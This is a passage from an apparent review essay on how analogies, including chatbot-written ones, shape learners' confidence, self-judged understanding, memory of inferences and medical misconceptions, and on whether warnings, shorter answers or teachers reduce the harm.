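In 2025 Griffin and colleagues ran a similar test with 61 students and 37 statements of one or two sentences each. One statement said that most of the thickened crust beneath the Himalayas extends downward, and half of the students also read the words "just as most of a floating ice cube is under water". Students rated their expected understanding at an average of 3.45 with the analogies and 2.96 without them, and none of the 37 concepts got a lower average rating with its analogy. The analogies made the statements about nine words longer, but length can't explain the increase, because students otherwise gave lower ratings to longer and more complex statements.

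The students were predicting how well they would understand something they had not yet read. The higher predictions would be justified if the analogies helped. The second experiment could test this, using full textbook passages that contained the same statements. After each passage, students predicted how many of five test questions they would get right.

This time the analogies raised neither students' predicted scores nor their actual scores. Both groups were overconfident, expecting on average 1.19 more correct answers out of five than they got, or 24 percentage points. The analogies made overconfidence worse only on weathering, where students who read them overestimated their scores by 1.07 questions, compared with 0.23 for students who did not. This difference arose mostly because the students who read the analogies did worse on the test.

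Griffin and colleagues suggest that the rest of the text masked the effect of the analogies. The statements made up only about a quarter of the sentences, and the analogies added about 64 words to each text. A reader of 1,000 words about uplift has much more to judge by than a reader of one sentence about ice cubes. The question also changed from how well students expected to understand a text to how many test questions they would get right, and people may answer the second more realistically.

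A chatbot's answer is often only a paragraph or two long, and an analogy can take up much of it. If analogies raise confidence when readers have little else to judge by, such an answer should affect them more as the single statements did than as the full texts did. This is an inference, since neither experiment used texts of that length. It is consistent with Shao and colleagues' study, in which pupils who read GPT-4o's analogies alongside short textbook explanations were more confident. But a chatbot's answer also explains the concept, as the full texts did and most of the single statements did not.

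Even a brief rise in confidence could matter because readers use their confidence to decide what to do next. Griffin and colleagues suggest that an analogy may make students who skim a textbook for its key sentences feel that they already know a concept, so they skip the section that explains it. They also suspect that an analogy could make people read the following sentences less carefully, even if their confidence has returned to normal by the end. That might explain the lower scores on weathering and uplift, but the researchers did not measure how the students read. A chatbot user similarly has to decide after each answer whether to ask another question or move on.

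The illusion of explanatory depth may also be hard to correct by reading more. In some of Rozenblit and Keil's studies, people who had discovered how little they knew about a device then read an expert's explanation. Their ratings of their own understanding rose again, sometimes above where they had started. Rozenblit and Keil took this as a sign that people had read and understood the explanation. Griffin and colleagues doubt this, because their own students greatly overestimated how well they understood explanations they had just read. If they are right, a person who realizes that they can't explain enzymes and asks a chatbot about them may end up overestimating their understanding again.

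### Judging one's own understanding

Analogies can also mislead readers about which subjects they have understood, even if they don't raise confidence overall. Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues (2018), in *When Analogies Harm*, studied this by measuring metacomprehension accuracy. Students read five texts, predicted a score out of five after each one, and then took the five tests. The researchers calculated the correlation between each student's predictions and scores:

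r = Σ(p − p̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here p is the student's prediction for a text, s is the score on it, and p̄ and s̄ are that student's averages. The result is 1 if the scores rise exactly in step with the predictions, 0 if the two are unrelated, and −1 if the scores fall exactly as the predictions rise. Take two imaginary readers who make the same predictions:

| Text | Both predict | Reader A scores | Reader B scores |
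|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Vision | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Blood circulation | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Weather | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Lightning | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Both readers expect an average score of 3 and get an average of 2, so they are equally overconfident. But the correlation between expected and actual scores is 0.71 for reader A and −0.71 for reader B. If they had time to reread one text, both would choose the one on weather, where they expected to do worst. That would be a good choice for A, but B already understands weather better than atoms. Real readers fall between the two, with an average correlation of about 0.27 in earlier research.

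Wiley and colleagues' texts were about 550 words long. Half of the 83 students in the first experiment read versions with an added analogy of about 190 words, which compared the atom to the solar system, for example, or the eye to a camera. At the end, all the students described what they had based their predictions on. Some mentioned superficial signs, such as how interesting or long the text was, or how much of it they would remember. Others had asked themselves whether they could explain or connect the main ideas. This second group was judging the quality of their situation models, the psychological term for a reader's mental picture of how a process works.

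The second experiment, with 98 students and six texts, integrated the analogies into the explanations instead of placing them at the start. It left out the text on atoms because that text's analogy, the solar system, was the only one that had not seemed to improve understanding in the first experiment.

| Average correlation between predictions and scores | No analogies | Analogies |
|---|---|---|
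| First experiment, superficial signs | 0.20 | −0.13 |
| First experiment, ability to explain | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Second experiment, superficial signs | 0.19 | −0.12 |
| Second experiment, ability to explain | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Analogies made judgments less accurate among the more than 60% of students who relied on superficial signs, though the difference was statistically significant only in the second experiment. Wiley and colleagues take the negative averages to mean that these students did worst on the topics they thought they understood best. The averages are so close to zero that it is safer to conclude that the students' predictions were useless for deciding what to reread. Analogies did not harm the students who judged their understanding by whether they could explain the process.

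In the second experiment, the analogies also improved learning scores, from about 2.2 to 2.6 out of five, and the gain was equal for both kinds of student. The superficial judges therefore learned more science from the analogies but became less able to tell which science they had learned.

The students' average predictions did not change in either experiment, so the analogies did not make students more confident overall. This may be because these texts, like Griffin and colleagues' long ones, gave students plenty of other material to judge by. Wiley and colleagues think the effect depends on the reader and the comparison. For instance, a keen photographer might feel too sure about the text that compares the eye to a camera, but no surer than anyone else about the text that compares blood vessels to plumbing.

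The students in these two experiments chose their own ways of judging, so those who asked whether they could explain the process may have differed from the rest in other respects. To address this, a third experiment gave 100 students analogies and randomly assigned them one of two instructions. Half were told what kind of questions to expect and asked to consider, for example, whether they could explain digestion to a friend. The other half were asked to consider how easy, interesting or familiar the text was and how much they would remember. The average correlation was 0.34 in the first group and 0.06 in the second.

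That is a large difference, but it was much smaller and not statistically significant under two other measures of accuracy. Because all the students read analogies, the experiment can't show whether the instruction is more useful with analogies than without them.

Asking "could I explain this?" may be a less reliable check of understanding when the analogy is flawed. The question exposes gaps, such as a step in digestion that the reader can't describe, but a flawed analogy can fill a gap with something false. After reading that enzymes are like a conductor, a student could tell a friend that one enzyme senses what the cell needs and signals to the others when to speed up. The explanation has no obvious gap, so the student would reasonably conclude that they understand the subject. Wiley and colleagues did not test this, but their more careful readers might still miss the kind of flaw that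 worries critics most.

### Remembering an inference as something read

Readers who don't check an explanation as they read it may think about it again later, from memory alone. By then they may have forgotten which parts the text stated and which they inferred.

Blanchette and Dunbar (1999), in *Memory for Analogies and Analogical Inferences*, had students read about a political debate over either legalizing marijuana or spending public money on sports stadiums. Half of the students also read a closing paragraph with an analogy that compared either the marijuana ban to Prohibition or sports teams to people who overcharged for generators during an ice storm in Quebec. The Prohibition paragraph said that the ban on alcohol had led criminal organizations to take over the trade, but left readers to draw the parallel with marijuana.

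A week later, 44 students returned and wrote down everything they could recall from the text. Among those who had read a three-page version, 75% of the analogy group included at least one inference that the text did not state. So did 25% of the students who had not read the analogy, since people can think of drug gangs without a comparison to Prohibition. Only 2 of the 12 students in the analogy group mentioned the analogy, so most had remembered a conclusion but not the comparison it came from.

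The results were different for a one-paragraph version. Seven of the 11 students who had read an analogy with it remembered the analogy, and they were not significantly more likely than the others to report inferences as part of the text. The groups were tiny, but the difference may also apply to chatbots. Someone who gets one short answer about enzymes may remember that comparing them to a conductor was only a comparison. Someone who spends an evening asking a chatbot about metabolism may be more likely to forget the conductor and remember that one enzyme is in charge. If so, long answers would be more likely to leave readers with false memories, though short ones would still be more likely to make them overconfident.

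Blanchette and Dunbar (2002), in *Representational Change and Analogy*, followed this up with four experiments using a recognition test, in which people say whether they have seen each sentence before. Some sentences came from the text, some were new, and some were inferences from the analogy. One inference was that people still smoke marijuana despite the law but have to buy it on the black market. According to Bharj and Hegarty (2015), in *A Postcolonial Feminist Critique of Harem Analogies in Psychological Science*, people who had read the analogy mistook an average of 54% of the inferences for sentences they had seen. The effect also appeared when readers were unfamiliar with the subject, as people asking for a science explanation usually are.

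People make this mistake even with inferences they would rather reject. In a 2005 study by Perrott, Gentner and Bodenhausen, which Bharj and Hegarty also describe, people read about the status of gay people in society. Half of them then read about the historical persecution of left-handed people. This group wrongly recognized an average of 37% of the analogy's inferences as statements they had read, regardless of their attitudes toward gay people or how sound they thought the analogy was.

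To test whether these people were only recognizing familiar wording, Perrott and colleagues added sentences that used almost the same words but didn't follow from the analogy. One inference was that gay people differ in ways that society can easily accommodate, and its counterpart was that society can't easily accommodate them. People who had read the analogy were no more likely than the others to think they had seen the counterparts, so wording alone can't explain the effect.

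Bharj and Hegarty's own experiment comes closer to science. They gave 249 people a text about mating in coral-reef fish and other animals. One version called the animal groups "harems" and described human harems in the Middle East using colonial stereotypes. Its readers wrongly recognized 29% of the statements that applied the human description to animals. In two control groups that had not read the description, the figures were 13% and 15%.

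So about half of the errors would probably have happened without the analogy, and the 54% and 37% in the other studies must also include some errors of this kind. Bharj and Hegarty's test statements also repeated long stretches of the human description. Bharj and Hegarty acknowledge that people may have recognized the wording, and they had no matched sentences like Perrott and colleagues' to rule this out.

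The readers in these studies at least knew they had read a comparison, but in experiments Day and Gentner published in 2007, nobody told the readers to compare anything. Twenty students read nine short stories, some of which had the same plot as an earlier one. In one story, a wealthy widow dies in suspicious circumstances. Some students read that her niece then flew in from another city, and others read that she had been in town and suddenly left. In a later story, a rich man dies and his nephew flies to Rio de Janeiro, but the story doesn't say whether he is going to the funeral or fleeing the crime.

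About 20 minutes later, the students said whether various statements had appeared in the stories. They accepted 72.5% of the statements that matched the version of the earlier story they had read and 25% of those that matched the other version. Most had noticed that some stories were similar, but 80% said each story had made complete sense on its own. They didn't know they had used one story to understand another.

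A second experiment tested whether the first story had simply put an idea into readers' heads. In one of its stories, a scientist in Peru finds a strange lizard. Half of the readers learned that it was an unknown species and half that it was a mutation caused by pollution, but each version also mentioned the other idea later. In a parallel story, a biologist finds a strange sea turtle, and the text doesn't say why it is important. Readers accepted 58% of the statements that carried over the idea from the matching place in the first story, and 31% of those that carried over the other idea. They were matching the structure of the two stories, as Gentner's theory predicts.

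A third experiment suggested that people draw these inferences as they read, not just when they take the test. Students took about a third longer to read a later sentence if it contradicted the expected inference (182 milliseconds per syllable, compared with 137), because they had already inferred something the story hadn't stated. Readers expect to fill in gaps in stories, but a reader who does the same with an explanation of enzymes won't know they made an inference, so they will have no reason to check it.

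Remembering a statement is different from believing it. In *Falsa memoria de inferencias analógicas* ("False memory for analogical inferences"), Minervino and Oberholzer (2007) tested this difference with 120 psychology students in Buenos Aires. The students read about a driver who hits a woman after someone accidentally pushes her into the road. Half then read about an armed man who fires at the sidewalk to scare a youth and wounds him by mistake. This analogy suggests that the driver, like the gunman, is responsible for the harm.

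Students who had read the analogy were more likely to misremember the first text as saying, for example, that the driver must compensate the woman. But students who misremembered such statements agreed with them no more than students who didn't. Minervino and Oberholzer got the same result in a second experiment and concluded that the analogy had changed people's memory of the text without changing their opinion of the accident.

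Minervino and Oberholzer suspect that this serious objection to treating false memories as evidence of false beliefs doesn't apply to complete beginners. Everyone has views about traffic accidents and can judge a claim about one regardless of who made it, but someone who knows nothing about atoms can't judge a claim about them that way. A beginner who remembers inferring that electrons circle the nucleus may treat it as a guess, but may accept it as fact if they think the teacher said it. Minervino and Oberholzer did not test this, but if they are right, false memories are most harmful to the people who most need explanations.

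### What it takes to find a breakdown point

A reader who avoids all these mistakes still has to find the flaw. Someone who distrusts the conductor analogy can start by listing what they know about conductors: a conductor hears the whole orchestra, sets the tempo, and can stop the performance. They can then turn each fact into a question about the cell, asking whether one enzyme responds to the state of the whole cell, sets the pace for the others, and can bring everything to a halt.

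Knowing more about orchestras won't answer these questions. The reader can't reject the whole list either, since some enzymes do regulate the pace of a series of reactions. To find where the analogy fails, they have to know how cells control their enzymes, which is what they wanted the explanation to teach them.

Knowing that every analogy breaks down somewhere doesn't help beginners much. They can conclude that some of their inferences are probably false, but not which ones. To be sure of not being misled, they would have to reject all of them, and then they would learn nothing from the analogy.

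Comparing two analogies for the same thing can show readers that something is wrong without showing them what it is. For example, Gentner and Gentner's water and crowd analogies for electricity often lead people to opposite predictions about resistors wired in parallel. Someone who gets both answers can tell that at least one is wrong, even if they have never studied circuits. But they need to know something about circuits, or build one and measure it, to find out which.

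Readers who do know the subject can check each inference against what they have learned, but they have to stop to do it. Wiley and colleagues cite Donnelly and McDaniel's suggestion that an analogy may constrain knowledgeable students, who would otherwise have connected the new material with more of what they already knew. A biochemistry student who has learned how ATP slows the breakdown of sugar knows the fact that contradicts the conductor analogy, but may never think of it if the analogy makes sense as they read.

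## What a missed flaw does to medical students

Medical students study the same organs several times, first in outline and later in enough detail to treat patients. Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) argue in *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts* that the later courses often fail to repair the harm done by a misleading analogy. The researchers asked students open-ended questions about hearts, blood vessels and muscles, and kept hearing the same mistakes from those who had already taken the relevant courses.

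### A heart that stretches too far

The most detailed example is heart failure, in which the heart can't pump enough blood. Students commonly said that a heart fails because its muscle fibers have stretched too far, an idea that comes from confusing two graphs.

One graph plots tension against length for a single fiber of skeletal muscle, the kind that moves the limbs, in a laboratory. Inside the fiber, tiny arms called cross-bridges reach from one set of filaments to another and pull. Stretching the fiber a little makes it pull harder. If it is stretched a lot, the filaments overlap less, so fewer arms can reach and the pull weakens. The graph therefore rises, levels off and falls.

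The other graph describes the whole heart. According to Starling's law, the more blood fills the heart before a beat, the more it pumps out. This graph also rises and levels off, but in a living body it doesn't fall, because physical limits keep the heart's fibers from reaching the lengths at which they would weaken.

A student who treats the heart as one fiber matches volume to length and output to tension, then adds the missing downward slope, concluding that output falls when the heart overfills. In Gentner's theory this is an ordinary inference because it completes the pattern. It also seems to explain heart failure. In this account, an overfilled heart stretches its fibers too far, so it pumps less, fills with the blood it failed to pump, and stretches even more. Failing hearts really are enlarged, which seems to confirm this explanation.

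Spiro and colleagues say this reverses cause and effect. The heart weakens because the processes that activate its muscle break down, and it enlarges as a result of failing.

Students overlook activation because of another comparison, between heart muscle and skeletal muscle. Skeletal fibers always work at full activation, so a student can understand them without thinking about it, but activation in heart muscle varies. Students who assume that all muscles are alike leave it out, and overstretching is the only explanation they have left. Feltovich, Spiro and Coulson (1991), in *Learning, Teaching and Testing for Complex Conceptual Understanding*, add that teachers often introduce heart muscle through the simpler, more familiar skeletal muscle. They also found the overstretching account in medical textbooks and clinical teaching.

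Some students may have learned the overstretching account from an expert instead of inferring it from an analogy. According to *Cardiac sarcomere mechanics in health and disease* (2021), physiologists believed for decades that filament overlap was the mechanism behind Starling's law. *The Heart Is a Smart Pump* (2025) describes the modern view, in which the force of a beat depends on the state of the muscle as well as how full the heart is.

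Spiro and colleagues blame the analogy for the students' errors because those errors match the features of a skeletal fiber. They don't say how many students they interviewed or how many made each mistake, and they describe no comparison group that learned without the analogy. They also say that students mostly came up with the fiber comparison themselves. Some students could have started from the enlarged heart, decided that stretching was to blame, and only then used the fiber graph to support that conclusion.

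### Eight ways one analogy can mislead

Spiro and colleagues sort the misconceptions into eight types. They say the list is incomplete and that one misconception can belong to several types.

| How the analogy misleads | Example | What students get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A known difference has consequences that students overlook | Blood vessels are like household pipes | They explain all opposition to blood flow as resistance |
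| The familiar thing lacks something important | Blood pressure is like the steady pressure in a tap | They forget that each heartbeat has to accelerate the blood |
| Students add a feature that the target lacks | The heart is like a single muscle fiber | They think output falls when the heart gets too full |
| Students carry over the wrong value of a shared feature | Heart muscle is like skeletal muscle | They ignore changes in activation |
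| The analogy describes appearance but not cause | A failing heart is like a saggy balloon | They think stretching causes the failure |
| The picture is too coarse | Air sacs in the lungs are like soap bubbles | They miss what happens inside the thin wall, which explains why small sacs don't empty into larger ones |
| A technical term has an everyday meaning | "Compliance", which means stretchiness | They think vessels surrender to the blood or obey the nerves |
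| A loose description has the wrong associations | Blood "drains" from the arteries between beats | They forget that the arteries spring back and push the blood along |

The pipe example is the most worrying because the students knew that blood vessels, unlike the pipes in the analogy, aren't rigid. In a rigid pipe with steady pressure, resistance is the only important thing that opposes the flow, and it depends mainly on the pipe's radius. But in an artery, the heart also has to accelerate a mass of blood with every beat and stretch the walls to make room for some of it.

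The students had usually heard about the extra factors in class, but they explained them in terms of resistance. They said stretchiness matters because a stretchy vessel can change its radius, and they confused the density of blood, which makes it harder to accelerate, with its viscosity, or thickness. So a reader can know that two things differ and still not understand what follows from the difference.

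### When a good start gets in the way

Spiro and colleagues don't object to analogies for beginners, but they argue that an analogy that helps at first can later stop a student from learning more, because the student keeps reducing the concept to the part the analogy covers. They say this happens even when teachers and textbooks stress the analogy's limits. In *Cognitive Flexibility Theory*, Spiro, Coulson and colleagues extend the argument to introductory courses in general. These courses often test only whether students can recognize and recall what they read, so students can do well and still form habits of simplifying that hold them back later.

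Later teaching might fail to replace the analogy because the correct explanation is harder to understand. Feltovich and colleagues propose that a misconception lasts longer when it is simpler than the correct idea and when its parts support each other. Overstretching is easy to picture, while activation involves calcium, energy supplies and a lot of chemistry.

Spiro and colleagues accept simple analogies for people who won't study a subject further, and for details that don't matter much. Defenders of imperfect analogies say something similar, but the two sides disagree about students who do continue. The defenders expect a simple picture to be a step toward the accurate one for these students.

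A Finnish study gives the defenders some support. In *Conceptual change challenges in medicine during professional development*, Södervik, Mikkilä-Erdmann and Chi tested 119 first-year medical students on blood circulation before and after a six-week course, and again in their second year. Blood flows in two loops, one through the lungs and one through the rest of the body. Before the course, 31% of the students had the whole system wrong, for example by drawing a single loop. That share was still 28% after the course, but had fallen to 3% by the second year.

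Mistakes about individual facts, such as the names of vessels, were less stable, falling from 20% to 10% after the course and then rising to 32% in the second year. The second-year questions were different, which may account for part of both changes. Södervik and colleagues did not trace any of the misconceptions to analogies. Still, their results suggest that many students do correct a misunderstanding of a basic system, even if one course isn't enough. Misconceptions about heart failure may be harder to correct, since some textbooks and teachers had it wrong too.

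### Correcting one analogy with another

Spiro and colleagues doubt that warnings are enough to counter a misleading analogy. They propose adding more analogies, each correcting a particular flaw in the earlier ones. Their example is how a muscle fiber contracts, which teachers often compare to a rowing crew.

The rowing crew gives students a good picture of the cross-bridges, since both have many small arms that move back and forth. But a crew moves a boat in one direction, while the cross-bridges pull filaments toward the middle from both sides, so Spiro and colleagues put two crews in the boat, facing each other. Oars also slip through the water, whereas cross-bridges attach to a filament and pull it along, so they add a turnbuckle, a device with a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together when you turn it. The rods and the sleeve keep their length, as the filaments do, and can move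 only a limited distance.

A turnbuckle has no arms, so students also need to keep the rowers in mind. It also doesn't show why a fiber can't stretch forever. Students use a finger trap for that, a woven tube that gets thinner and tighter as you pull on it, as the covering around the fiber does. They add a ship's officer who calls out which rowers should pull on each stroke, to show that only some cross-bridges work at any moment. To keep track of these pictures, students imagine them laid over each other and focus on the one that suits the question.

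Each new analogy can introduce flaws of its own. The officer chooses individual rowers, for example, so a student might conclude that something in the muscle chooses individual cross-bridges. The conductor analogy for enzymes has the same flaw. The method also requires an author who knows exactly where each comparison fails.

Spiro and colleagues had little evidence that their set of analogies for muscle works. By 1988 they had completed no formal experiments and relied on informal use, in which they say novices came to understand muscle well. They also invited readers to consider how much they had learned from the pictures, but readers are poor judges of that. Richland and Zhao prefer several aligned comparisons to one vivid analogy, which is a reason to try the method but doesn't show that this set of analogies prevents misconceptions about muscle.

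### A diagram mistaken for a path

A small study of the electrocardiogram (ECG) shows how a picture meant to correct one misconception may create another. An ECG records voltages on the skin as electrical excitation spreads through the heart. At any moment, this excitation can be summed into a single arrow. The arrow's tip traces a loop during each heartbeat, and the ECG shows that loop as seen from one side. The ECG line rises when the arrow points toward the viewer and falls when it points away. If the arrow points sideways, the line stays flat, no matter how much of the heart is active.

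For *A qualitative study on the development and rectification of advanced medical students' misconceptions*, Trauschke (2019) interviewed ten German medical students who had already studied the subject, and eight had misconceptions. Six thought that a higher line meant more excitation, three that it meant more excited cells, and two that it meant a stronger contraction (some held more than one view). Trauschke traces all of these misconceptions to the everyday idea that more is up. In fact, the line peaks while excitation is still spreading through the heart's main chambers, and the number of excited cells peaks later.

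Each student then thought aloud while watching an animation that turned the loop into an ECG. Five of the eight showed signs of learning. One of them, called Justus in the study, had said that excitation was greatest at the highest peak, but now explained that the line showed which way the excitation was moving.

A student called Laura kept her old misconception and seemed to gain a new one. She thought the loop showed the actual route of the excitation through the heart, and described the signal traveling down the wall between the chambers and back up. The loop is an abstract diagram, not a comparison with something familiar, but Laura treated a feature of the picture as a feature of the heart, and an analogy can cause a similar mistake.

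Trauschke warns against concluding that the animation caused any of these changes. The study had no comparison group, the sessions lasted only 45 to 60 minutes, and nobody retested the students later. Ten students are also too few to show how common such mistakes are. Trauschke thinks Laura's misconception would make abnormal ECGs harder to understand, but calls this an assumption. The students did not interpret any abnormal ECGs.

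### From a false belief to a patient

A misleading analogy can harm a patient only if a student gets a false belief from it, keeps the belief through later courses, uses it to think about a case, and treats the patient worse as a result. Spiro and colleagues observed that students who had finished the relevant courses held false beliefs that matched analogies, and inferred that the analogies had caused these beliefs. They weren't studying AI. Jones and colleagues found misleading analogies in AI-made biochemistry videos but did not test what viewers believed afterward.

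Other researchers have found students using false beliefs to reason about patients on paper. In *Causal Reasoning about Complex Physiological Mechanisms by Novices*, Chawla and Patel analyzed 40 exam essays by second-year medical students. The question described a man with a clot that blocked the artery to his right lung and half of the vessels in his left, so all the blood from the right side of his heart had to pass through the remaining quarter of his lungs. That quarter normally receives about 1.5 of the 6 liters the heart pumps each minute. His heart was pumping 3.5 liters a minute, all of it through that quarter, so the flow there had more than doubled.

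Nineteen of the 40 students said blood flow to the left lung had fallen. Chawla and Patel think some of them forgot that the blocked blood had to go somewhere. Others seem to have made their own analogy between the two lungs. The right lung was completely blocked and received no blood, so they reasoned that the half-blocked left lung must receive half as much as usual. These students were explaining why the man was short of oxygen, not deciding how to treat him.

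Feltovich and colleagues describe a mistake that comes closer to a treatment decision. A student was considering a patient with severe vomiting, which removes acid from the body, and diarrhea, which removes bicarbonate, a base. The student concluded that "it's better to do both of them at the same time" because the losses would balance. The losses might partly cancel out, but the patient would lose even more water. Feltovich and colleagues attribute the mistake to treating acid and base as simple opposites and ignoring the rest of the body, rather than to an analogy.

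It is less clear that misconceptions lead to wrong diagnoses. In the Finnish study, 31 of the students later read about a patient with a clot in the lungs. Of the 16 who had earlier had misconceptions about circulation, 11 failed to diagnose it, compared with 6 of the 15 who had not. The gap was large but, with so few students, not statistically significant. In the full group of 119, students who knew more about circulation also explained swollen legs better, but the correlation was modest (0.32). More knowledgeable or hardworking students might do better on both tests anyway.

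Chawla and Patel also give a reason to expect a weak connection. In earlier research by Patel's group, experienced doctors who used basic science to explain a case did not seem to diagnose it more accurately. If doctors mostly recognize diseases by their symptoms, a false belief about the mechanism may do little damage.

None of these studies followed students into the care of real patients, so the last step, from a false belief to worse treatment, is an assumption. A wrong explanation can support the right treatment. RemNote's *Heart failure*, an online study guide with no named author, teaches the overstretching account. It says that diuretics, drugs that remove fluid from the body, help by reducing the stretch and so restoring the muscle's strength. Doctors do prescribe diuretics for heart failure, but to relieve the build-up of fluid. A student who believed the guide would choose a suitable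 drug for a partly wrong reason. The belief would be more dangerous if a decision depended on how strongly the heart muscle was activated, which the overstretching account leaves out.

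## Whether warnings, shorter answers or teachers help

Students who think hearts fail from overstretching might not believe this if their first lecture had included one more sentence about how a heart differs from a muscle fiber. If simple fixes like this work, misleading analogies are a less serious harm, because teachers and AI companies could prevent most of the damage while still using the analogies.

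A fix can help readers detect a flaw, stop them from believing something false, or improve what they learn. A fix that does one of these may not do the others. For example, readers who ignore a chatbot won't believe its errors, but they won't learn from it either.

### Saying where the analogy fails

Science educators have long recommended telling students where an analogy stops. The best-known procedure is Shawn Glynn's Teaching-With-Analogies model, which is based on what expert teachers and textbook authors do. CSUN, a university in California, lists its six steps in a guide for teachers. A teacher following them would introduce electric current, remind the class how water flows through pipes, pick out the features that matter, match them to the circuit, warn students where the match fails, and only then draw conclusions.

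David Treagust's FAR guide (for Focus, Action, Reflection) adds work before and after the lesson. Beforehand, the teacher considers whether the concept is hard enough to need an analogy and whether students know the familiar thing. During the lesson, the class discusses how the concept and the familiar thing are alike and unlike. Afterwards, the teacher considers whether the analogy confused anyone and how to improve it. Treagust and Allan Harrison, in *Teaching and Learning with Analogies*, call analogies "two-edged swords". A chatbot can easily follow Glynn's steps, but it usually has no information about whether a reader understands plumbing, and it gets no facial cues when the reader is confused.

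Some evidence suggests that these procedures work as a whole. Ballard, in *An investigation of the effectiveness of using analogies in teaching and learning*, used the FAR guide to prepare five analogies for 154 students aged 12 to 18 at a school in Queensland. After the lessons, their test scores rose and their misconceptions fell considerably. But the thesis reports no comparison group, so ordinary lessons might have done as well. The analogies were also livelier than an ordinary lesson (one was an outdoor game and another a paper craft activity), which could have helped by itself. Ballard also designed the analogies to have as few mismatches as possible, so there was less for a warning to correct.

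May (2001) found that elaborate analogies in a text about cells improved middle school pupils' explanations and drawings. This also supports explaining an analogy thoroughly, but it doesn't show how much stating the analogy's limits contributes.

To test whether a warning about an analogy's limits helps, researchers would have to give two groups the same analogy, add the warning for only one group, and then ask both about the point it covers. They should also ask about other places where the analogy fails, because readers might assume that everything the warning doesn't mention is accurate. No one appears to have run this test on analogies written by a language model.

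A warning seems likely to help, because a beginner can't work out from the pipe analogy that wires follow a different rule, but can easily read a sentence that says so. But the medical students in Spiro and colleagues' research knew that blood vessels aren't rigid like pipes, and they still explained all opposition to blood flow as resistance. Telling them again that arteries stretch would probably not have changed much. A more useful warning would give the consequence, which is that the heart has to push some of the blood into the stretching walls as well as along the vessel.

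According to BOLD's *How can analogies promote learning?*, younger pupils need the most guidance because they are more likely to focus on superficial similarities. A one-sentence warning at the end of a chatbot's answer may therefore help a ten-year-old less than it would help a medical student.

Writers also have to find where an analogy breaks down before they can tell readers. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined the teaching plans of 75 graduate teaching assistants who had learned to use a structured tool for designing analogies. Most used it systematically, and their comments suggested that they had become more aware of the need to discuss where analogies break down. Even so, some of their analogies gave human intentions to things that have none, without addressing the problem. The conductor analogy for enzymes has the same fault.

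### Changing how the chatbot answers

Li and colleagues found that learners missed most of the errors planted in a statistics chatbot's answers. They then tested two changes to a chatbot's wording, making the answers shorter and expressing uncertainty in every answer.

Learners detected more of the errors that involved logical fallacies when answers were shorter. They didn't consult other resources more often, so they probably found these errors by examining the answer itself. Readers can more easily see that a conclusion doesn't follow when the reasons for it are only a line or two away.

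Shorter answers may not help much with flawed analogies. Logicians count false analogy as a fallacy, in which someone argues that two things must be alike in one respect because they are alike in another. In a science explanation, though, the reader often makes that inference, so it doesn't appear in the text even when the answer is short.

Shortening an answer could even make an analogy more misleading. The model may keep the vivid comparison but drop the explanation of how the two things correspond and where the comparison fails. The result would resemble the one-sentence textbook analogies that made students expect to understand more geology. Developers who want short answers would need to tell the model which parts of an analogy to keep.

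Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make the chatbot's expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep learners engaged even when they stop relying on it. The study was quasi-experimental, so it has the same weakness as the earlier one.

One would expect mixed effects from a warning that never changes. If every answer sounds doubtful, learners can't tell from the wording which ones are wrong, and they can protect themselves only by trusting all of them less, including the correct ones. Expressing uncertainty is more useful when it varies with how likely the answer is to be right. Ashbach (2025), in *UC Irvine study finds mismatch between human perception and reliability*, reports that people overestimate how reliable language models are and that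 wording that conveys uncertainty can help.

A warning about an analogy needs to be even more specific. "This comparison may not be perfect" is true of every analogy, so a pupil learns nothing about wires from it. "This comparison doesn't show how much more current a thicker wire carries" is more useful because it identifies one limit and lets the pupil keep using the rest of the analogy.

### Warning and training readers

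Many chatbots display a warning that they can make mistakes. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief tested such a warning with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13 at a school in Tokyo. The pupils practiced solving pairs of equations with a tutoring program in which a cartoon fox called Maddox gave hints. Before each of three solution methods, a randomly chosen group saw a message that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance. The others saw a message asking them to read the guidance carefully. This is a better comparison than showing them no message, because any pop-up might make pupils pay more attention.

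| Average per step | Warned about mistakes | Asked to read carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Hints requested | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| Pupils' error rate | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Time spent | 1.60 | 1.36 |

Only the difference in hints was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The warning changed how pupils worked, but it can't have helped them catch errors, because Maddox made none. The researchers had written all the hints in advance. They had also planned to measure learning, but many pupils missed the final test when classes were cancelled.

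Pupils who had just read that Maddox's advice might be wrong asked Maddox for more advice. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the pupils may have wanted to clarify hints they doubted, or may have become less sure of their own work. They also acknowledge that asking for more hints isn't necessarily a sign of careful thinking. Asking the same source again is a poor way to check an analogy, because a reader who doubts the conductor comparison and asks the model to say more may only get a longer version of the same comparison.

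Training might help more than a pop-up warning. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, people who knew more about chatbots were more likely to reach the right one, and people who trusted the chatbot more were less likely to. This is only a correlation, and people who know a lot about chatbots may also be better educated or more careful, so a course on chatbots might not have the same effect.

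In the opinion article *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) say that a few hours of instruction can make students pay more attention to where information comes from. This habit helps with checking facts, but an analogy that a chatbot has just made up has no source to check. Readers would need a different habit, such as asking which parts of the analogy correspond to which parts of the science, then checking any important conclusion in a source that doesn't use the analogy. Nobody seems to have tested whether a short course could teach this.

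### Putting a teacher in between

A teacher can find out what students believe and choose an analogy to correct it. Harrison and Treagust's *Teaching and Learning with Analogies* describes a ninth-grade teacher, Sally, who realized that her students thought a flashlight uses up electric current, a reasonable mistake since the light dims as the batteries run down. Sally compared the current to a continuous train. A train that fills the whole loop of track can't lose carriages on the way around, so the analogy addresses the students' exact mistake. A chatbot that receives only the question "how does a flashlight work?" lacks the information about the students' beliefs that Sally used to choose her analogy.

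Shao and colleagues tested what teachers do with analogies written by a model. A physics teacher and a biology teacher at a Chinese high school each taught two classes of 25 pupils for a week, for 12 lessons in all. Each teacher used GPT-4o's analogies with one class and taught the other as usual. The teachers used six of the 13 analogies the researchers offered, and edited three of those six.

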